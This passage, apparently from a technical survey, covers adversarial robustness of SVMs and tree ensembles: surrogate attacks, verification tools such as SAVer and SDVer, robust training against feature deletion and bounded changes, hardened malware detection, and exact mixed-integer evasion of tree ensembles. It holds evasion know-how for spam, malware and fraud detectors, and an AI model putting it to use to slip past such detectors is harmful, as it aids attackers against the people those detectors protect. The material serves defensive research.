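The quotient attack also worked when computed on a surrogate model instead of the target. Han and Rubinstein trained five RBF SVMs on separate sets of 10,000 digits and used each to attack the others. Between 65% and 72% of the attacks succeeded within 15 steps. When the target was an RBF network rather than an SVM, 61% to 69% succeeded.

A successful attack proves that the minimum evasion distance is no larger than the change it made, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the distance is larger than the change it tried, because another search might succeed. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) estimates the minimum distance by running an attack at different sizes and narrowing down the smallest that works. By this measure, kernel machines trained on attacked inputs were the most robust of the models it compares. But each estimate is an upper limit, so the ranking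 would favour kernel machines if the attack searched them less effectively than the other models.

### What can be proved about a kernel machine

A proof of robustness needs a lower limit on the minimum evasion distance. One such limit extends the formula for linear classifiers, because a kernel SVM is linear in another space. The kernel k(x, x′) equals the inner product of two vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′), that represent the inputs in that space. The SVM has a weight vector f there, and its length follows from the support vectors:

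‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The point φ(x) therefore lies at a distance of |g(x)|/‖f‖ from the boundary. With an RBF kernel, changing the input by an L2 distance r moves φ(x) by at most √(2γ)·r. An attacker therefore needs a change of at least

r(x) ≥ |g(x)| / (√(2γ) ‖f‖)

This is a Lipschitz bound, since it limits how fast the score can change. It is quick to compute but often far below the true distance, because the attacker cannot reach most points in the other space. In the one-feature example, ‖f‖ is about √2 and the bound is half the score. With b = 0.1, the bound guarantees a distance of 0.23, while the true distance is 5.48. With b = −0.1, it guarantees 0.13, while the true distance is 0.52.

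For a fixed score and ‖f‖, a larger γ lowers this guarantee, even though it makes gradient descent more likely to fail. Retraining with another γ also changes the score and ‖f‖, so the guarantee may rise or fall.

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, compute a lower bound on the score. Their program, SAVer, takes an input, allows every feature to change by up to δ (an L-infinity limit), and tracks the whole range of values through the calculation of g. If the lower bound is positive, no allowed change can make a malicious input pass as legitimate.

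The simplest version uses interval arithmetic, which keeps only lower and upper limits for each quantity. It loses accuracy when the same feature occurs more than once. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. A linear score uses each feature once, so for two classes the interval is exact and its ends correspond to the strongest L-infinity attacks.

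For polynomial and RBF kernels, SAVer also writes each feature as a centre plus a labelled uncertainty, for example 5 + ε₁ with ε₁ between −1 and 1. The label records where the uncertainty came from, so matching terms can cancel. Multiplication and exponentials introduce errors, which SAVer collects in a single extra term because a separate term for each support vector would make the calculation too slow.

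Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the gain with a polynomial SVM that has four support vectors. At the point (5, 1), with each feature allowed to change by up to 1, interval arithmetic bounds the score between −9.2 and 12.7. The labelled version bounds it between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the label cannot change. Neither version is always better, so SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap of the two ranges.

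If this range includes zero, SAVer has neither proved robustness nor found an attack. With several classes, this can happen even for linear SVMs, because SAVer bounds each pairwise vote between classes separately, and the worst cases for different votes may require different changes to the input.

In a comparison based on the first 100 MNIST test images, SAVer proved an RBF SVM robust on every image when each pixel could change by up to 0.03 of its range, and a polynomial SVM of degree 9 robust on 96.7%. A tool called DeepPoly proved robustness on about 80% of images for a neural network trained to resist attacks and about 10% for an ordinary one, according to figures that Ranzato and Zanella read off published charts. The difference may partly reflect the tools, since a network may be more robust than DeepPoly can prove. The changes were also small, at about 8 of 255 grey levels, whereas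 the attack on logistic regression described earlier shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reported no other known verification method for SVMs. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) later proposed one that gives tighter bounds for RBF kernels. The method rewrites the SVM as a small neural network. For an RBF kernel, the network subtracts each support vector from the input, squares the differences, adds them up, applies the exponential and takes the weighted sum. An equation links each stage to the one before.

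Finding the lowest score exactly is generally intractable, so Liu and colleagues allow the equations to be violated and add a weighted penalty for violating them. For any choice of weights, the minimum of this relaxed problem cannot exceed the true lowest score, so a positive minimum proves robustness. The relaxed problem also splits into small pieces that are easy to solve. The program, SDVer, repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise this minimum.

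Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on four pairs of image classes, using 100 test images per pair. Both proved the same number of images robust with linear kernels. SDVer proved as many or slightly more with polynomial kernels, and clearly more with RBF kernels. SDVer was no faster than SAVer, could take up to about 10 million rounds of adjustment, and handled only two classes at a time.

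Both teams tested only images and limited the change to each pixel separately. The attacker in the PDF experiment instead has one budget for the whole file. To cover every way of adding up to 10 keywords, separate limits would have to let each of the 100 counts rise by 10. That would also allow files with 1,000 added keywords, so an SVM that withstands every attack within the budget could still fail the test.

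## Training linear and kernel classifiers to withstand changed features

Verification measures how far an attacker must change an input to evade a trained classifier. To increase that distance, a defender can account for the attack during training. For any candidate weights, the defender finds the highest-loss version of each training example that an attacker could produce, then looks for weights that keep the loss on those versions low.

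The loss is usually the SVM's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m = y·g(x) is the example's margin. The margin is positive when the classifier labels the example correctly, and the loss is zero once the margin reaches 1.

### Preparing for deleted features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, studied an adversary who can delete up to K features from each example by setting them to zero. In a linear classifier, feature j contributes y·wⱼxⱼ to the margin, so the adversary does the most harm by deleting the K features with the largest contributions.

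Suppose four features contribute 1.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The margin is 2.1 and the loss is zero. With K = 1, the adversary deletes the first feature, the margin falls to 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.1. With K = 2, the margin falls to 0.1. If three features had contributed 0.7 each, the margin would still be 2.1, but deleting one would leave 1.4. Training on the worst case therefore favours weights that spread the evidence across features.

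The difficulty is that the worst deletion depends on the weights, which training is still choosing. Let aⱼ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 otherwise. The margin then falls by

s = max Σⱼ aⱼ y wⱼ xⱼ, with Σⱼ aⱼ = K

Globerson and Roweis turned this into a convex problem in two steps. They first let aⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves the maximum unchanged because the adversary gains nothing by splitting a deletion between features. They then replaced the maximum by its dual, a minimisation with the same value:

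s = min K z + Σⱼ vⱼ, with z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼ xⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0

The variable z acts as a flat price per deletion, and vⱼ covers whatever feature j contributes above that price. In the example with K = 1, a price of 0.8 leaves 0.4 to cover for the first feature, and the total is 1.2, the loss of margin found above. Every permitted choice of z and v gives a total of at least s, so training can minimise over them and the weights together:

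minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ)

Here C sets how heavily errors count. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves to its global optimum. It has about nd variables for n examples and d features, compared with n + d for an ordinary SVM, so it was practical for roughly a thousand examples and a thousand features.

Globerson and Roweis compared the method with a linear SVM on twelve pairs of MNIST digits, training on 50 images per digit and removing up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. Both classifiers made more errors as pixels were removed, but the SVM's error rose faster. On Spambase, with 50 training messages, the method made fewer errors than the SVM even when no features were deleted. On 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox, it made fewer errors than the SVM until about 20 of the 185 terms had been deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers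 did no better than labelling every message legitimate.

The digit tests deleted pixels at random, although the training had prepared for the worst case. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) reports that training on the average loss over random deletions gave fewer errors on this kind of test, and concludes that the average case is the better one to consider. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) reports a similar advantage for SVMs trained with random deletions, clearest when more than half the features were missing. Training for the average case suits random failures, such as failing pixels in a camera, but these results provide little evidence about how well it works against an attacker who chooses which features to remove.

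Deletion also covers only part of what a spammer can do. A good word attack adds words that are absent from a message, but the adversary in this model cannot use those words because they contribute nothing to the margin.

### Features of unequal value

In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) gave each feature a value and let the adversary delete any set of features whose values total at most N. They also capped the size of every weight, which stops the classifier from relying on a few features. They required a larger margin when the adversary deletes less than the limit.

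Their linear program, written out in full, needs a separate constraint for every set of features the adversary might delete. With 57 features and five deletions, that means about 4.2 million constraints per training example. A relaxation and dual like those of Globerson and Roweis reduce the program to a size proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The smaller program is exact when every value is 0 or 1 and approximate otherwise.

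Even so, training on MNIST required a server with 16 GB of memory. Dekel and colleagues therefore offered a second method based on the perceptron, an algorithm that reads one example at a time. For each example, the adversary deletes the features whose removal does the most damage. If the resulting loss is positive, the algorithm shifts the weights of the remaining features towards the correct label, then moves any weight that exceeds the cap back to the cap. The final classifier averages the weights from all the rounds. This method needs only a fixed amount of memory, but it was somewhat less accurate than the linear program against deletion.

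One of their tests shows how heavily an ordinary SVM can rely on features that predict the label perfectly in training. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped a fifth of the labels, and then added two features that each equalled the label exactly. When they deleted both of these at test time, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing. The linear program's error was 22%, against a best possible rate of about 20%, but the feature values it was given had marked the two extra features as the ones most worth protecting.

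On real data, Dekel and colleagues used a greedy attacker who deleted the features with the largest contributions relative to their value. Their methods beat the SVM on breast cancer records, Spambase and two sets of digits. They matched the method of Globerson and Roweis on the first two and beat it on the digits, where many pixels carry overlapping information. The results again depended heavily on the values assigned to the features. When every MNIST pixel had the same value, even a small budget let the attacker ruin all the classifiers. Dekel and colleagues avoided this by giving informative pixels higher values, so that deleting them used more of the attacker's budget. A defender can do the same only if the informative features are in fact harder for the attacker to change.

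Their guarantee for corrupted features assumes that the adversary picks the features but random noise replaces their values. Suppose 100 features lie between −1 and 1 and no weight exceeds 1. By their bound, there is at most a 1% chance that random values with an average of zero lower the margin by more than about 30, since most of the noise cancels. An attacker who chose the values could lower it by 100.

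### A budget for each example or for the whole training set

Evasion attacks more often limit the size of a change than the number of deletions. Suppose the attacker can add any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ e to an example. The margin can then fall by as much as e‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. The hinge loss never decreases as the margin falls, so the worst-case loss on one example is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + e‖w‖\*)

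Training on this loss is a convex problem, and it requires no search for attacks because the formula already accounts for the strongest one. Because the extra term e‖w‖\* is inside the hinge, an example with a margin of at least 1 + e‖w‖\* adds nothing to the loss.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, asked what happens if the adversary instead has one budget c to divide among all the training examples, so that Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. They proved that the worst total loss is then

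c‖w‖\* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The extra term is now outside the hinge, where it is an ordinary regularisation penalty, the kind that designers add to keep weights small and avoid overfitting. With an L2 budget, the result is the standard SVM. (The standard version squares the norm, which gives the same classifiers for a suitably adjusted penalty.)

The proof depends on where the adversary spends the budget. A change of size r raises the total loss by at most r‖w‖\*, so no way of dividing the budget can add more than c‖w‖\*. The adversary adds exactly that amount by spending everything on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because its loss rises with every unit of change. Take three examples with margins of 3, 1.2 and −0.5, and suppose ‖w‖\* is 1:

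| Adversary's budget | Loss at margin 3 | Loss at margin 1.2 | Loss at margin −0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 for each example | 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 shared by all three | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The equality requires training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly, so that every choice of weights misclassifies at least one example. If the only training example had a margin of 1.2, the adversary would use 0.2 of the budget before the loss began to rise, and the penalty would be larger than the actual increase in loss.

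Regularising an SVM does not necessarily make it resist evasion, because a spammer can alter every message, and altering one does not use up the budget for the next. A shared budget would have to be 10,000e to allow a change of e in each of 10,000 training messages, and the adversary could then spend all of it on a single message. Conversely, separate budgets that covered every way of spending a shared budget c would each have to be c, so 10,000 messages could change by 10,000c in total, which Xu and colleagues consider overly conservative. An adversary with a shared budget also does best by altering a message that is already misclassified, which a spammer has no reason to do because that message already gets through.

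Mislabelled training data make this worse. A legitimate message that someone has marked as spam may have a margin of −5, and so a hinge loss of 6. Robust training with a budget for each example raises the loss to 6 + e‖w‖\*, which pushes the weights down to guard against changes to a message that nobody will disguise. Counting errors instead of adding up hinge losses would limit the influence of such an example, but Dekel and colleagues point out that minimising the count is a difficult combinatorial problem.

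Xu and colleagues were as interested in noise and ordinary accuracy as in attackers. With enough data, one can pair almost every test example with a nearby training example of the same label and treat the test set as a slightly disturbed copy of the training set. The penalty then limits how much worse the classifier does on new data. For security, the theorem is useful because it shows which norm of the weights to penalise for each kind of change. A defender who expects L1 changes should penalise the largest absolute weight, and one who expects L-infinity changes should penalise the sum of the absolute weights.

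### What resistance costs in accuracy

Preparing for an attack can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs even when the defender has unlimited training data. Suppose 101 independent features have averages of +μᵢ in malicious inputs and −μᵢ in legitimate ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. One strong feature has μ = 2 and the other hundred have μ = 0.2. If an attacker can change inputs of either class by up to e, a linear classifier with its threshold at zero has an accuracy of

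Φ( (w·μ − e‖w‖\*) / ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Different attacks call for different weights:

| Weights | No attack | L-infinity change of 0.3 | L1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to μ | 99.8% | 69.0% | 92.1% |
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 95.5% | 50.0% |
| All equal | 98.6% | 20.4% | 97.7% |

Each row uses the best weights for one of the columns. The L-infinity attacker can move every weak feature by more than its average, which makes those features misleading, so the best classifier drops them. The L1 attacker can cancel out the strong feature, so the best classifier gives it no more weight than the rest. In this example, protecting against one attack lowers ordinary accuracy by about one or two percentage points and leaves the classifier highly vulnerable to the other attack.

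Linear regression has a similar worst case. For an input x with the target value y, the largest squared error is

(|y − w·x| + e‖w‖\*)²

With a single training example, attack-aware training fits the example exactly when e is smaller than ‖x‖, using the weights with the smallest dual norm that allows this. When e exceeds ‖x‖, it sets all the weights to zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm of the weights, instead shrinks the prediction gradually as the penalty grows. Attack-aware training and ordinary regularisation are therefore related in regression too, but they can produce quite different models.

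### Support vector machines that expect malicious inputs to move

In spam or fraud detection, only spammers and fraudsters have a reason to disguise their examples. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) trained SVMs using the worst-case loss on malicious examples and the ordinary loss on legitimate ones. They proposed two limits on the changes an attacker could make.

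In the free-range model, the attacker can move each feature a fraction C_f of the way to its lowest or highest possible value. In the restrained model, the attacker picks a legitimate target xᵗ, such as the average legitimate input, and can move feature j towards it by at most this fraction of the gap:

C_ξ (1 − C_δ |xⱼᵗ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |xⱼᵗ|))

Suppose a word occurs twice in a spam message and six times in the target, with C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5. The fraction is 1 − 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.75, so the attacker can raise the count by 3. The fraction shrinks as the relative gap grows because a heavily altered message is assumed to be worth less to its sender. In both models, taking the same kind of dual as for deletion turns training into a convex program.

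To test the SVMs, Zhou and colleagues moved each malicious test example part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. They deliberately used a different attack from the ones in training. These are the accuracies for the restrained model:

| Data and classifier | No attack | Moved 30% | Moved 50% | Moved 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, ordinary SVM | 88.4% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% |
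| Spambase, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Spambase, C_δ = 0.1 | 83.6% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| Web spam, ordinary SVM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 65.9% | 51.2% |
| Web spam, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |
| Web spam, C_ξ = 0.9 | 82.2% | 80.3% | 74.9% | 67.1% |

A moderate setting lost one or two points without an attack and gained about 9 to 11 points when the examples moved halfway. Zhou and colleagues write that the restrained model suffers no loss on web spam when there is no attack, but their figures show it losing 1.6 points at C_ξ = 0.5 and 4.9 points at C_ξ = 0.9, with almost no loss only at the mildest settings.

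The free-range model lost much more accuracy on web spam. At C_f = 0.5, its accuracy without an attack was 68.4%. A linear classifier has no reliable features left when an attacker can move every feature most of the way across its range. From C_f = 0.7 upwards, accuracy stayed at 60.6% however far the examples moved, apparently because the classifier labelled every page as spam.

The restrained model can also miss attacks that introduce new features, such as a spammer adding good words. In the web spam tests, Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1. The formula then gives a fraction of zero for any feature that is zero in the malicious input and positive in the target, so the classifier is trained as if the attacker will never introduce that feature.

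### Bounded weights for Android malware

Drebin is a malware detector that reads an Android app without running it. It records which permissions, system calls, web addresses and other items the app contains, and passes these yes/no features to a linear SVM. Demontis and colleagues redesigned the SVM in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), using the argument for even weights. An attacker who changes K yes/no features can lower the score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. They therefore kept the usual SVM objective and added a lower and an upper limit for every weight:

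minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)), with wⱼ between its lower and upper limits

The problem remains convex. After each gradient step, the training algorithm moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. To choose the limits, Demontis and colleagues simulated attacks on held-out apps and maximised the clean detection rate plus 0.01 times the average detection rate under attack. The small factor kept them from giving up much clean detection for security.

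The limits on the weights can differ between features, and the selected limits allowed larger positive weights than negative ones. The attacker then gains less by adding harmless-looking features, which is usually easy, and has to remove suspicious ones, which may break the app.

The data set contained 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained on 30,000 apps and kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. They allowed false alarms on 1% of legitimate apps and gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features, while the SVM with bounded weights fell to that rate after fifteen. The paper describes this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although fifteen is only 7.5 times two. Most of the difference comes from the largest weight, which averaged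 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the bounded one.

They also tested a classifier that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random subset of the data and features. Averaging made the weights somewhat more even, with the largest about 1, and gave the best detection rate without an attack, above 96%. Under attack, however, the averaged classifier's detection rate fell faster than the bounded SVM's.

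Demontis and colleagues describe the bounded SVM's loss of detection in the absence of an attack as slight. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) rebuilt the defence to test it with modified apps, and the new version also performed worse than the ordinary SVM on unmodified ones. The paper attributes this partly to the defence and partly to a training procedure that converged less well, so the gap probably overstates how much bounding the weights harms performance. A version of the bounded SVM that used only features from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, did significantly worse without any attack because those features, though hard to remove, leave out too much of the evidence.

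With bounded weights, an attacker needs to make more changes, but evasion is still possible. After enough changes, the malicious apps' feature vectors were almost the same as those of legitimate apps, and no classifier can separate identical vectors. The defence works best if an app stops functioning before its author can make that many changes.

### Choosing a kernel against evasion

Methods for linear classifiers are hard to extend to kernel machines. Globerson and Roweis could not extend theirs because deleting a feature changes the kernel values. Xu and colleagues extended their theorem by letting the adversary move the points φ(x), up to a shared total distance, in the space where the kernel machine is linear. If the kernel varies smoothly, a small change to an input moves φ(x) only a little, so protection in that space also protects against small changes to real inputs.

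This protection is loose for two reasons. An RBF kernel can separate any training set without contradictory labels, so the regularisation penalty is only an upper limit on the damage. The budget also covers points that no input can reach, which made the Lipschitz bound loose too.

Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, recommend choosing the kernel to suit the expected attack. The RBF kernel depends on squared distance, so if a keyword count already differs from a support vector's by 10, raising the difference to 11 multiplies the similarity by e^(−21γ). The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₁), depends on L1 distance, and the same step multiplies the similarity by only e^(−γ). An attacker who concentrates changes on one feature therefore gains far less per step against the Laplacian kernel. For words that are either present or absent, the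 two kernels are identical, and γ alone determines how much one word can affect the similarity.

Russu and colleagues also suggest penalising the two kinds of error differently in training and adjusting the kernel's parameters, so that the boundary encloses the legitimate data more tightly, as Biggio and colleagues had advised. For instance, a higher penalty for missed malicious examples tends to push the boundary towards the legitimate class. Russu and colleagues' experiments on spam and PDF malware supported the approach.

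These are modest adjustments to a standard SVM, which is part of their appeal. Russu and colleagues observe that earlier defences based on robust optimisation and game theory were rarely used in practice because their theoretical conditions were hard to meet, they were complex to implement and they scaled poorly.

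## Finding the smallest evading change to a tree ensemble

Gradient attacks fail on a tree ensemble because its score is constant inside each box-shaped region of feature space, but this also means the attacker only has to compare a finite number of boxes.

### From one tree to two

Each leaf of a single decision tree corresponds to one box of inputs, and the tests on the path to the leaf give the box's limits. To move an input into a box with the smallest change, the attacker changes only the features that lie outside the box's limits, moving each to the nearer limit. The size of that change is the distance to the box. The minimum evasion distance is the smallest distance to any box whose leaf has the other label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that one pass through the tree is enough to find this minimum for L-infinity changes.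 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extended the method to every Lp norm.

An ensemble is harder because the trees divide the same space in different ways. Take two trees whose scores are added:

- Tree A gives −1 if x₁ is below 3, and +2 otherwise.
- Tree B gives +1.5 if x₂ is at least 5. Otherwise, it gives −2 if x₁ is below 4, and +1 if not.

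At the point (2, 4), the sum is −1 − 2 = −3. Papers on tree ensembles usually start from a negative score, so the attacker in this example wants a positive one. (Reversing the sign of every leaf gives the convention used so far.)

There are six ways to pick one leaf from each tree, but tree A's −1 and tree B's +1 cannot occur together, since one needs x₁ below 3 and the other needs x₁ to be at least 4. The other five are possible:

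| Tree A | Tree B | Sum | Nearest point to (2, 4) | L1 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −3 | (2, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1.5 | 0.5 | (2, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | −2 | 0 | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | +1 | 3 | (4, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| +2 | +1.5 | 3.5 | (3, 5) | 2 | 1 |

The smallest L1 evasion raises x₂ to 5. Raising x₁ to 3 is an equally large change, but it makes the sum exactly 0, and evasion requires a positive sum. Under the L-infinity norm, raising both features by 1 is no larger a change than raising one by 1, and it brings the sum to 3.5.

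### Why large ensembles are hard

Listing every combination quickly becomes impossible. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each has 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Most contain contradictory conditions, but no known method quickly finds the best of the remaining combinations in every case.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proved that even deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem where the task is to find values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x₀ is true, or x₁ is false, or x₂ is true".

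The proof turns each clause into a tree that tests the clause's three variables. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. If the formula has m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path gives −m, and every other leaf gives +1. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores m. If any clause fails, the score is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

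Finding the smallest evading change is still hard for an attacker who already has an input with the other label. Adding a tree that gives a huge positive score whenever an extra feature exceeds 1,000 makes a distant evasion obvious, but finding out whether a closer one exists still requires solving the 3-SAT problem.

The proof depends on there being both many trees and many features. Chen and colleagues showed that K trees with at most n leaves each and d features can be checked exactly in time that grows no faster than the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With two features, even a large ensemble divides the plane into a manageable grid. The proof also concerns the worst case, and ensembles trained on real data may be much easier to check.

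### The attack as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and gave it to a commercial solver. In the two-tree example, the program has three threshold variables, which must be 0 or 1:

- p is 1 if x₁ is below 3
- q is 1 if x₁ is below 4
- r is 1 if x₂ is below 5

It also has a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Let a₁ and a₂ stand for tree A's leaves (−1 and +2), and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for tree B's (+1.5, −2 and +1). For L1 changes, the program is:

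minimise (2 − p − q) + (1 − r)

subject to

- p ≤ q
- a₁ = p and a₂ = 1 − p
- b₂ + b₃ = r and b₁ = 1 − r
- b₂ ≤ q and b₃ ≤ 1 − q
- −a₁ + 2a₂ + 1.5b₁ − 2b₂ + b₃ ≥ 0.1

The objective is the distance from (2, 4). Its first part is 0 while x₁ stays below 3, 1 once x₁ reaches 3, and 2 once it reaches 4. The constraint p ≤ q prevents the program from treating x₁ as below 3 but not below 4. The next three lines make each tree use exactly one leaf, the one its tests lead to. The last line requires the label to change. Constraints in a solver must use "at least" rather than "more than", so the right-hand side is a small positive number. With 0, the program would also accept (3, 4), where the sum is 0.

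The leaf variables can be continuous because the constraints force each one to be 0 or 1 once the threshold variables are integers. The solver therefore has fewer integer variables to search over.

A solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy. The minimum is then about 0.89, with r at about 0.11. No real input has that value of r, but the result proves that any evading change has a size of at least 0.89. The solver then tries r = 0 and r = 1 separately. With r = 0, the best solution has whole numbers and a size of 1. With r = 1, the size is at least 1.03 even if p and q can be fractions. The solver can therefore discard that branch, which proves that 1 is the minimum. This method, called branch and bound, may have to split the problem an enormous number of times on a large ensemble.

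Other norms change only the objective. For L0, the part for x₁ becomes 1 − p, and for squared L2 it becomes 4 − p − 3q. For L-infinity, the program minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to each feature. The attacker can also add constraints that keep the input valid. For example, if three yes/no features each stand for one type of payment card, a constraint can require exactly one of them to be 1.

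### Trees compared with other classifiers

Kantchelian and colleagues used exact attacks to compare tree ensembles with other models at telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They trained on 11,876 images and measured the minimum evasion distance for 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The comparison covered eight models:

| Model | Test error | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
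| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network | 0.25% | Upper limit |
| RBF SVM | 0.25% | Upper limit |
| Boosted trees trained on attacked images | 0.20% | Upper limit |

Among the seven ordinarily trained models, boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to evade under the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, despite their low error rates. The logistic regressions were harder to evade, although they had at least six times the error of the boosted trees. One likely reason is that crossing a threshold in a tree has the same effect however small the margin. If a pixel is just below a threshold, brightening it very slightly can change the score as much as turning it white.

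The RBF SVM appeared to be the hardest of the seven models to evade. But Kantchelian and colleagues could not compute exact distances for it or for the neural network, so they used gradient descent for L1, L2 and L-infinity, and changed one pixel at a time for L0. The SVM had γ = 0.04, and gradient descent often failed at similar values in Han and Rubinstein's later tests on other digits. Searches can greatly overestimate distances. On a boosted ensemble for the same two digits, Chen and colleagues found that a label-only attack needed an average L-infinity change of 0.152 of the pixel range, while the exact minimum was 0.057, or about 15 of 255 grey levels. The evidence that the trees are easier to evade than the linear models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the SVM is the hardest to evade.

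The solver also had not finished after a day on the boosted trees trained on attacked images. These trees were harder to evade than the SVM in L0, but easier to evade than ordinary boosted trees in the other three norms.

All these results come from a single task with two classes. Pixels can vary independently, unlike many features of payments or programs. Kantchelian and colleagues also tuned the models on the test images, which makes the error rates somewhat optimistic. Results on tabular data vary widely. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) chose an L-infinity limit for each of six datasets, based on how easily an ordinary forest could be evaded. On Adult, a common tabular benchmark, the median accuracy of ordinary random forests fell only from 85% to 84% under attack. On a set of fraud records, with a limit of about 0.00015, it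 fell from 77% to 10%, and the median accuracy of boosted trees fell from 76% to 3%. Gerlach and colleagues compared only tree-based models, so it is unclear whether a linear model or an SVM would have done better on the fraud records.

### Faster bounds from groups of trees

A defender often needs only a guarantee that no change within some limit alters the label. Chen and colleagues developed a much faster way to get one. Their method keeps only the leaves that an attacker can reach within a given L-infinity limit, then adds up the highest reachable leaf value from each tree to get an upper bound on the score. If this bound is negative, no allowed change can make the score positive.

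The bound is often too high because the chosen leaves may have incompatible conditions. Suppose the best leaves of two trees give +3 and +2, but one requires x₁ < 3 and the other requires x₁ ≥ 4. These leaves add 5 to the bound, though no input can reach both.

To find out which combinations of leaves are possible, Chen and colleagues build a graph in which each leaf is a vertex and two leaves are joined if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all the boxes share at least one point. A set of leaves, one per tree, is therefore possible exactly when every pair in it is joined, that is, when the set forms a clique.

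Finding every clique in a large ensemble takes too long, so the method first divides the trees into small groups, such as pairs. It lists the possible combinations within each group, takes the highest score from each group, and adds these scores up. This removes contradictions within groups but not between them. The overlap of several boxes is also a box, so the method can treat each combination as a leaf of a larger tree and merge the groups again. The bound gets tighter with each round of merging and becomes exact once all the trees are in one group. Chen and colleagues stopped after one to three rounds and used a ten-step binary search over the limit to find the largest distance they could guarantee.

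They compared the method with the exact program on ordinary boosted ensembles, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Data | Exact average distance | Time per input | Guaranteed distance | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| MNIST 2 and 6 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.585 s |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.14 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47.2 s | 0.0005 | 0.404 s |
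| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.29 s |

On HIGGS, the method was more than 3,000 times faster and guaranteed 79% of the exact distance. The web spam result was the loosest, at 66%. (For HIGGS and the ten-digit task, the exact averages cover 50 inputs and the guaranteed ones 500, because the solver was so slow.)

Dropping the whole-number requirement from the program is a poor alternative. On HIGGS, this took 50 minutes per input and gave a lower bound of only 0.00035, an eighth of the true distance. In the two-tree example, it gave a bound of 0.89 on a true distance of 1, but allowing fractions loosens the bound more when there are many trees.

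### Limits on the total change

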